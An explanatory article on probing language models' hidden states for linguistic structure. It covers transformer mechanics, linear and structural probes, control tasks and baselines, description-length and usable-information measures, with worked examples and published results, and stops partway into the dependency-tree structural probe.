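# Probing language models for syntactic structure, entity roles and the direction of relations

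## Hidden states, probes and the structure they are tested for

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word from the words before it. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and nobody can tell what a list encodes by looking at it. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from those numbers alone. The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers that used classifiers trained on word vectors. Probing has since become the usual way to study what language models encode about language. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues) reviews 274 such studies from the years up to August 2023 and finds that 74% used probes.

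Much of this research concerns structure, such as which word in a sentence depends on which, who acts on whom, or which of two places is the capital of the other. Researchers still disagree about whether the vectors encode such structure or only patterns of wording that tend to occur with it. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) frames the question as "linguistic abstraction" against "surface-level statistical patterns".

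### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. A vector is a list of numbers, with 512 per token in the original transformer and several thousand in most large models now. At this point the vector is static, meaning that a token gets the same one wherever it occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the limits of static vectors with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road instead of the chicken, but a static vector for "it" is the same in both sentences and can't reflect the difference.

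Attention is the mechanism that brings in the context. At its core it is a weighted sum. For the token at position i the model computes

aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢᵢxᵢ

where x₁ to xᵢ are the vectors of the tokens up to and including this one, and the α's are positive weights that add up to 1. If "it" gives a weight of 0.5 to "chicken", 0.3 to "road" and 0.2 to itself, the output is half the chicken vector plus three tenths of the road vector plus a fifth of its own. To find the weights, the model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices, which yield a "query", a "key" and a "value" for that token. The better the query of "it" matches the key of "chicken", the larger the weight. The measure of the match is the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The values, rather than the raw vectors, then go into the sum. A transformer runs many of these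 computations side by side, each with its own matrices, so that one of them can favour neighbouring words while another favours, for example, the subject of the verb.

The model adds the result to the token's existing vector instead of overwriting it. A feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, then makes a further addition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps roughly like this, leaving out some rescaling:

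x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Language models usually have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin. A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. A sentence of seven tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore has 224 hidden states, and a researcher can apply a probe to any of them.

Most current models process text from left to right. The attention sum stops at position i, so a token's hidden state never depends on later tokens. In the two chicken sentences, the hidden state of "it" is identical at every layer because "tired" and "wide" come after it. Only the hidden state of the last token can contain information about the whole sentence, so many researchers read that one. In the BERT family, older models that appear often in the probing literature, attention runs in both directions.

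Earlier transformers encode word order by adding a position vector to each token's table entry. Most recent ones, as Zhang and colleagues explain, leave the entry unchanged and apply the position to the queries and keys, so that it affects the attention weights.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to probe for whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The researcher collects sentences, labels each one 1 (plural) or 0 (singular), runs them through the language model and saves one hidden state per sentence, always from the same layer and position. The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. The researcher then fits a classifier to most of the saved states and measures its accuracy on the rest. Only this held-out accuracy counts, since a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set.

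The plainest classifier for the job is logistic regression, which Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and w · h is their dot product. The number b is added to this product. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the probability that the label is 1. For example, suppose a toy hidden state is h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.5. Then w · h + b = 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the probe predicts "plural", though without much confidence.

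Training means choosing w and b so as to make this quantity small:

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N training examples, and y is the correct label of each. The expression in square brackets makes the total large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small, which helps stop the probe from memorising the training examples. Wang and colleagues choose λ by trying values on a fifth of their data, then test the probe on collections of sentences from elsewhere. The separate test data is needed because data used to tune a probe no longer gives a fair test of it. For a property with more than two labels, w becomes a matrix with one row of weights per label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score.

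A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so it succeeds only if the labels differ along some fixed direction in the space of hidden states. A bigger classifier could compute the answer itself or memorise it. Some linear probes memorise too, so careful researchers also report selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a matched task with arbitrary labels. Even a perfect score would show only that the information can be read from the hidden states. Belinkov stresses that it would not show whether the language model uses that information.

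Researchers also choose which token positions to read from. Some average the hidden states of all the tokens. Wang and colleagues use the last token, which is generally a punctuation mark, and Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the full stop when they analyse left-to-right language models. The full stop is practical because it is the same token in every sentence, so any difference in its hidden state between two sentences must come through attention.

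### Trees, phrases, roles and facts

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence in two main ways. Take "The dog near the cats barks". In a dependency tree every word but one hangs from another word, its head:

```
barks
└── dog            (subject)
    ├── The        (determiner)
    └── cats       (modifier)
        ├── near   (preposition)
        └── the    (determiner)
```

The one word without a head, here "barks", is the root. In a newer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) require such a tree to have a single root, exactly one head for every other word, and exactly one path from the root to each word. Each link also has a type, such as "subject". Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates sentences in more than 100 languages, defines 37 types.

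The other drawing shows constituents, groups of words that form a unit, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase: The dog near the cats
│   ├── noun phrase: The dog
│   └── prepositional phrase: near the cats
│       ├── preposition: near
│       └── noun phrase: the cats
└── verb phrase: barks
```

A dependency tree has no nodes for phrases, only links between words. Both kinds of tree differ from the plain string in the same place. In the string, "barks" is next to "cats", while three words separate it from "dog". In the dependency tree, "barks" is one link from "dog" and two from "cats". English verb agreement follows the tree, so the verb is singular because "dog" is. One family of probes uses this mismatch and tries to recover the tree from distances between hidden states.

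Neither drawing is enough to tell who did what to whom. Linguists describe this with roles such as the agent, the one who acts, and the patient, the one that the action affects. Hockenmaier, in the university course *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, gives the pair "Tom broke the window" and "The window was broken by Tom". Tom is the agent and the window is the patient in both, but the grammatical subject is Tom in the active sentence and the window in the passive one. The subject can also be an instrument, as in Hockenmaier's example "The new gadget opened the jar". Linguists have never agreed on a full list of roles, and some schemes define separate roles for each kind of event. The coarse distinction between agent and patient is enough for much probing work.

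Facts about the world have a similar structure. A common notation represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is the capital of, France). Here, "subject" and "object" refer to positions in the triple rather than grammatical roles, so "France has Paris as its capital" expresses the same triple even though France is the grammatical subject. A relation is directional if it can hold from A to B without holding from B to A. "Is the capital of" is directional, but "borders" is not, since if France borders Spain, then Spain borders France.

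Swapping the two entities in "Paris is the capital of France" gives the reversed statement "France is the capital of Paris". A reversed statement is a more demanding test item than most false statements because it contains exactly the same words as the original. By contrast, one probing set-up in Zhang and colleagues' survey compares "London is the capital of England" with claims that London is the capital of France or Germany. Those false claims contain a word that the true one lacks, and a probe could in principle use that word to tell them apart.

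### Why the words alone are not enough

In a numerical example of the difficulty, each word has a static vector of two numbers: Paris (3, 1), is (0, 1), the (1, 0), capital (2, 2), of (1, −1), France (1, 4). The crudest way to represent a sentence is to add its words' vectors.

| Statement | Sum of the word vectors |
|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (3, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (2, 2) + (1, −1) + (1, 4) = (8, 7) |
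| France is the capital of Paris | (1, 4) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (2, 2) + (1, −1) + (3, 1) = (8, 7) |

The sums are equal, and would be for any choice of vectors, because the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Averaging only divides both sums by six, so the averages are equal too. Even a more complex probe must give both statements the same label, because its input is (8, 7) for both. On a test made up of true statements and their reversals, it will therefore get one of each pair right and score exactly 50%.

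Adding a position vector to each word does not help distinguish the two statements, because both fill the same six positions and their totals change by the same amount. The position has to combine with the word before the vectors are summed, for example by multiplying each word's vector by the number of its place in the sentence. The true statement then totals (25, 30) and the reversed one (35, 15), so a linear probe can tell them apart.

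Zhang and McCoy make the same point with digits, where a plain sum of vectors cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Their remedy is the tensor product representation, an older idea from cognitive science. It gives each role a vector, multiplies every number in an item's vector by every number in its role's vector to form a table, and adds up the tables. With the role vectors (1, 0) for "first entity" and (0, 1) for "second entity", the true statement gives a table with the numbers for Paris in the first column and those for France in the second. Reversing the statement swaps the columns. Linking an item to its role in this way is called binding. A linear operation can recover the item in any role as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

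Distinguishing a statement from its reversal therefore requires at least word order. A transformer has access to word order from the first layer, so it would not be surprising if the two statements produced different hidden states.

Word order alone does not capture the structure of a relation. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has Paris as its capital" state the same fact, but Paris and France swap roles if the roles are "first entity" and "second entity". If the roles are "capital" and "country", each entity keeps its role in both sentences, so only this second set encodes the relation. A probe trained on a single sentence pattern cannot distinguish the two sets, because the first entity in "X is the capital of Y" is always the supposed capital. It could even do well on reversals such as "France is the capital of Paris" by treating any sentence that starts with a country's name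 as false, but that rule would also accept the false sentence "Paris is the capital of Spain".

Surface statistics are patterns that a model or a probe can exploit without using any structure, such as which words occur, how often, next to what and in what position. The phrase "capital of France" is common in written English and "capital of Paris" is rare, so a count of three-word sequences would favour "Paris is the capital of France" over "France is the capital of Paris". To tell agents from patients, a model or a probe could treat the first noun as the agent, which works for most English sentences but fails on passives.

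A single example can fit more simple agreement rules than it first appears to. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, give "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping" as a case where a model must connect the verb with "cat" and not with the nearer noun. But both nouns are singular, so "is" agrees with either. Later, the paper uses "the dogs" instead of "the dog", so a rule that picks the nearest noun gives the wrong verb, "are". A rule that picks the first noun in the sentence still gives the right one. To detect that rule, a test needs sentences like "Near the cats the dog barks", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular.

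## How a probe can score well without finding structure

The simplest shortcut for a probe is a list of words and their labels. This works well for part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on, because most words nearly always have the same label. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tested a dictionary that gives each word a label based on the training data. It labelled 86% of English words correctly without using a language model. The same method labelled 68% of dependency links correctly from the two words that each link joins.

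A probe could score well by recovering the word from its hidden state and then recalling the label it learned for that word. Its accuracy would show only that hidden states encode which word they belong to, which is already known.

### Memorised words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise by also training it on a control task, which has no linguistic content. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the collection is labelled an adverb, whatever the sentence. Because grammar doesn't help predict these labels, the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag, and it can only guess for words that did not occur in training. They define selectivity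 as the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, a 2018 model that predates BERT. ELMo has a layer of static word vectors and, above it, two layers that bring in context by processing the sentence word by word in both directions. On the lower of these two layers they got the following results, in per cent:

| Task and probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
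|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head of each word, bilinear probe | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe for parts of speech scores 97.2 on the real labels and 71.2 on the meaningless ones, a difference of 26.0, so even this simple probe memorises a good deal. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores only 0.1 points higher on the real labels but 21.6 points higher on the meaningless ones, so its extra size mostly helps it memorise. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowers its score on the real task.

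The last two rows concern dependency trees, where the probe must pick each word's head. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their hidden states through a learned matrix. In the control task, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The larger probe is 3.3 points more accurate on the real task, but it does even better on the control task.

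Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's lower contextual layer has higher part-of-speech accuracy than the upper one (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the lower layer, so the probe relies more on word identity there.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached its score by memorising. High accuracy on control labels may also come from information in the hidden states rather than from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the classifier with a trained prompt. It reached 74.48% on arbitrary labels, which made it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that hidden states can contain nothing relevant to random labels. That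 assumption is wrong because the labels depend on word identity, which hidden states encode.

Control tasks are still used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging using the original method. But a control has to match the shortcut a probe might use, which is not always word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in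 question scored higher than this control, by an average of about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Untrained networks and bare word vectors

Researchers can also replace the language model instead of the labels. They train the same probe on static word vectors, or on the hidden states of a network with random weights, and compare the scores. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) made the comparison with untrained networks well known. According to Hewitt and Liang's summary, untrained networks scored close to trained ones on part-of-speech tagging, and the trained ones scored clearly higher only when the probe had less training data.

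A probe can score well on a random network because the network still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. The mixing scrambles the information but erases little of it, so a probe with enough training examples can learn to recover it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran the comparison on a range of tasks. They kept ELMo's static word vectors and put random weights in the layers above. The probe receives only the vectors of the one or two words or phrases in question. These are the accuracies, again for the lower contextual layer:

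| Label to predict | Word vectors only | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of constituent | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Type of dependency link | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

A result such as "94% of dependency types recovered" does not show how much of the score comes from training. In this table, context adds 13.1 points to the word vectors' score for dependency types, but an untrained layer already supplies 9.4 of them. For semantic roles, such as agent and patient, an untrained layer supplies 3.3 of the 10.8 points, so training accounts for most of the gain.

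Probes can also reach similar scores for different reasons. On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's upper layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) found that probes rely heavily on quirks of the test sets when run on random networks, and less when run on trained ones.

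Sometimes a baseline outperforms the probe. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) classified questions in seven languages. In Arabic, a conventional statistical classifier reached 97.4%, against 85.7% for the best probe. But in English, Japanese and Korean, the language model's representations gave scores 10 to 20 points above such baselines.

Subtracting a baseline score has a flaw of its own. Suppose a hidden state encodes the part of speech only where the word leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a probe on these hidden states would score below one on plain word vectors, and the subtraction would give a negative number. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the word vector to both probes:

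performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

Here B is the word vector, h is the hidden state and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the empty half of the input. The score then measures what the hidden state adds to the word vector, with no penalty for what the hidden state lacks. With plain subtraction, part-of-speech information in the transformer RoBERTa seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors faded, and that the rest lasted much deeper into the network.

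### Neighbouring words

Word vectors are a weak baseline if a hidden state also encodes neighbouring words. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) used a probe to predict the word one, two or three places away from a token, given only that token's hidden state and a vocabulary of 8,282 words. With BERT's hidden states, the probe correctly predicted the next word 62.3% of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2%. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. With static word vectors, accuracy was between 6% and 12%, since some words predict their neighbours even without context.

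These figures include only exact matches, so a probe that recovers "walked" instead of "walks" counts as wrong. A close match would be just as useful for many purposes, so the figures probably understate how much context is available.

Much of grammar is visible in a window of a few words. A word between "the" and "barks" is very likely a noun and the subject of "barks", and a probe can predict both without a syntax tree. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to rule this hypothesis out, and that the usual baselines aren't enough to do so. Control tasks measure only how well a probe memorises single words. Static vectors contain no context, so beating them shows only that context helps. Untrained networks mix in context, which makes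 them the best of these baselines, but a trained network could beat them just by preserving the neighbouring words in a form the probe can use more easily.

The hypothesis also gives another possible explanation for the popular finding that the early layers of such models are best for parts of speech and the middle layers for syntax. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, while words two or three places away are easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6. Probing accuracy on tasks that need a wider window would therefore peak in later layers even if no layer encoded a syntax tree.

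Training a model to predict words may create a related shortcut. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses mathematically what a linear probe can read from such a model. In "traveled to Jordan", the context also makes other place names likely, and together these names are evidence for the label "location". The paper shows that the logarithm of this evidence is approximately a linear function of the learned vector. A linear probe can therefore assign the correct label by using what the model has learned about which words fit the slot.

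The context-only hypothesis is hardest to rule out when neighbouring words are informative. One solution is to choose sentences where those words mislead, such as "The dog near the cats barks", in which "cats" is next to the verb but "dog" is its subject. Another is to remove the words' meanings, and researchers have done this by testing tree probes on nonsense words.

### How much effort a score takes

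Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed a hundred training examples and the other a million. Voita and Titov's measure, minimum description length, captures this difference. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

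In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the last label, number n. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The inner sum runs over the next block, from example tᵢ + 1 to example tᵢ₊₁, where hⱼ is the hidden state and yⱼ is the correct label. Mistakes and slow learning both add bits to the total, because each block is encoded using the probe trained only on the examples before it.

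Take 16 words with two possible labels, in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Suppose one set of labels is singular against plural and the other is arbitrary, and that each probe gives the same probability to every correct label in a block:

| Block | Singular or plural | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–4, no probe yet | 4 × 1 = 4 bits | 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| Labels 5–8 | p = 0.8: 4 × 0.32 = 1.29 bits | p = 0.5: 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
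| Labels 9–16 | p = 0.95: 8 × 0.074 = 0.59 bits | p = 0.7: 8 × 0.515 = 4.12 bits |
| Total | 5.88 bits | 12.12 bits |

Sending either set of labels without a probe would take 16 bits. After training on all 16 examples, the two probes might well be equally accurate, but the arbitrary labels took about twice as many bits to send.

Voita and Titov found cases in ELMo where a probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels than on real ones. On the static word vectors, a probe with two large hidden layers got 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels, but the code needed to transmit the labels was 173 kilobits long for the real ones and 302 for the arbitrary ones. Accuracy was higher on the arbitrary labels for eight of ten probe designs, while the real labels had the shorter code for all ten. A different method of computing description length directly includes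 the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and removes units that don't shorten the total. On the lower contextual layer, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more sharply than accuracy does, though the difference varies by task. For semantic roles, the code takes 381 kilobits with word vectors, 365 with an untrained layer and 212 with a trained one. For dependency types, the figures are 175, 106 and 74, so the untrained layer's random mixing of neighbouring words still gives about two thirds of the trained layer's saving over word vectors.

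Measures that reward fast learning need careful interpretation. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each of ELMo's word vectors to a copy of itself, which adds no information but makes it as long as the contextual hidden states. These doubled vectors did better than the contextual layer at identifying dependency types until the probe had more than about 2,000 training examples. The online code gives a worse score to probes that learn slowly at first, so vector length could affect it too.

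### Whether hidden states can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if probing is meant to find out how much information about structure the hidden states contain, the answer is known before anyone trains a probe.

Let S be a sentence, T a label such as a part of speech, and R the hidden states. H(T) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has R. The difference is the mutual information:

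I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that computing something from S can lose information about T but can't add any. BERT computes its hidden states from S and nothing else. Two different sentences practically never produce identical hidden states, so in principle one could also run the computation backwards and get the sentence back. Applying the theorem in both directions gives

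I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about structure as the sentence does. The same reasoning would apply to an untrained network, as long as it also gives different sentences different hidden states.

Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that finds structure and one that learns the task, so they consider the most accurate probe the best, however large it is. They therefore reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. They point out that selectivity penalises memorising, although knowing a language requires a lot of it. A control task also gives "love" a single label, although the English word can be a noun or a verb.

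Pimentel and colleagues tested large probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Finnish, 0.25 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.19 with fastText. In theory, BERT can't do worse, because a BERT hidden state determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, but the probes had too little data to use all the information in the hidden states. The team took this as a sign that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but left it to others to define ease.

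#### Usable information

One definition had appeared earlier in the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. So they fix a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes, and define

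H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same minimum without access to X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Decryption is an example.

The relation from the previous section gives a smaller one. Suppose that a hidden state consists of two numbers:

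| Statement | First entity is a country | Wording is "has … as its capital" | Entities in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 0 | 0 | yes |
| France has Paris as its capital | 1 | 1 | yes |
| France is the capital of Paris | 1 | 0 | no |
| Paris has France as its capital | 0 | 1 | no |

The two numbers determine the answer, so if the four statements are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can't recover it. Whatever its weights, its scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as its scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it can't score both correct statements above both reversed ones. Logistic regression can do no better than give every statement a probability of 0.5, which provides 0 bits of usable information. If the next layer adds a third number that is 1 whenever the first two agree, a linear probe can recover the full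 bit. That change is worth measuring, but mutual information doesn't reflect it because it is 1 bit at both layers.

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information, because numbering all sentences arbitrarily preserves as much information as BERT does, and nobody would study syntax by looking at the numbers. They treat the choice of V, the family of functions a probe can use, as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same framework, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that a linear probe can use.

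This seems a good answer to the objection, but it implies that a probing result always depends on the kind of probe used.

#### How powerful a probe should be

Preferring the simplest probe leads to odd conclusions. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues plotted accuracy against probe complexity instead of choosing one level of complexity. When complexity was most tightly limited, the best input was a code that only identifies the word. For part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, this code and fastText beat BERT at every complexity of linear probe. Choosing probes by accuracy alone, on the other hand, turns probing into the ordinary work of building taggers.

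They attribute much of the problem to easy tasks. The representations differed clearly when the probe had the harder task of finding the head of every word in a sentence. On a score that combines accuracy with simplicity, BERT got 0.57 in English, fastText 0.40 and random word vectors 0.39. In Marathi, for which they had far less data, BERT still scored slightly lower than fastText, at 0.25 against 0.27.

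Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments are also evidence against severe restrictions. With 1,024 training examples or fewer, the probe predicted dependency types better from BERT's static vectors than from its sixth layer, the best layer for the task. Their informal look at the results suggests that the probe first learns easy cues, such as the word "the" for determiners, which are plainest in the static vectors.

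In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose a less arbitrary limit on the probe. To measure what a component of the model could extract from the hidden states, the probe should have exactly the same form as that component. Their probe is built like one attention head, and it recovered most of a sentence's dependency tree from BERT and two related models. This information is therefore available to the next layer, but the result doesn't show whether the models use it.

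### Rebuilding hidden states from linguistic features

All of these probes predict a label from the hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, May 2026) reverses the direction with an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden state from known features of a word. For text, the syntactic set of features includes part of speech, type of dependency link and depth in the tree, and the lexical set is the word's fastText vector. The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and its score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the features do not predict.

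They then remove one set of features, refit the probe and see how much worse it gets. If all features together leave 60% of the variance unexplained, for example, and the figure rises to 63% without syntax, then syntax explains three percentage points of variance that the word vectors can't. An ordinary probe doesn't allow this comparison. It may predict one property with 94% accuracy and another with 70%, but the tasks differ in difficulty, and neither accuracy measures how much of the hidden state the property accounts for.

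The two measures differed widely for one of their speech models, which had been trained to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds fairly well from the model's top layers, but information about those sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the hidden states. Speaker identity explained those states almost completely.

In BERT, removing the lexical features hurt the reconstruction more than removing the syntactic ones, but removing the syntactic features still hurt it, even with the word vectors in place. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind, gave similar results. The method addresses the confound that the dictionary at the start of this section relied on. Syntactic labels correlate with particular words, so an ordinary probe may predict the label just by identifying the word. Shen and colleagues conclude that this correlation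 can't be the whole explanation.

The ranking of words above syntax is less certain, since a set of features can look important partly because it has many dimensions. The word vector has 100, and in a check on a speech model, compressing it to 25 left only about 57% of its contribution.

The control for word identity is also incomplete. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from these word vectors with only 63% accuracy, well below the dictionary's 86% (on different data). Some of the contribution credited to syntax may therefore come from word identity that the vectors did not capture. The syntactic features also include two surface features, the word's position and the length of the sentence. Finally, the lexical features describe only the word itself, so a part-of-speech label could still help by carrying information about the surrounding words. The result therefore does not rule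 out the context-only hypothesis.

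## Recovering dependency trees from distances between words

A probe that labels single words or pairs of words can't show whether hidden states encode the tree of a whole sentence. To test for the whole tree, researchers first turn it into numbers. The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The dog near the cats barks", the path from "near" to "barks" runs through "cats" and "dog", so the distance is 3. These are all the distances in the sentence:

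| | The | dog | near | the | cats | barks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **near** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **the** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **cats** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **barks** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Two words have a distance of 1 exactly when a link joins them, so a table of the distances between every pair of words shows which words are linked, but not the direction or type of the links. Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether this table can be computed from a model's hidden states in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Most later work on the subject builds on their method, the structural probe.

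### How the structural probe works

Hidden states encode much besides syntax, so the plain distance between two of them says little about the tree. The probe therefore multiplies each hidden state by a learned matrix B, which can shrink or remove whatever is irrelevant. Its prediction for the tree distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

This means subtracting one hidden state from the other, multiplying the difference by B, squaring each of the resulting numbers and adding them up. For example, suppose the hidden states are (1, 0, 5) for "dog", (1, 1, 1) for "cats" and (0, 0, 1) for "barks", and that B keeps the first two numbers and drops the third:

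| Pair | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cats | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, barks | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| cats, barks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before the multiplication, "cats" and "barks" are by far the closest pair. Afterwards all three distances match the tree.

The probe learns nothing except B, and it must use the same B for every sentence. Training looks for the B that makes this sum as small as possible:

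Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ Σⱼ | t(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here s runs over the sentences of a hand-annotated collection, |s| is the number of words in the sentence, and t(i, j) is the correct tree distance. If the probe predicts 1.6 for "cats" and "barks", the error for that pair is 0.4. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the total. When a word has several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average their hidden states.

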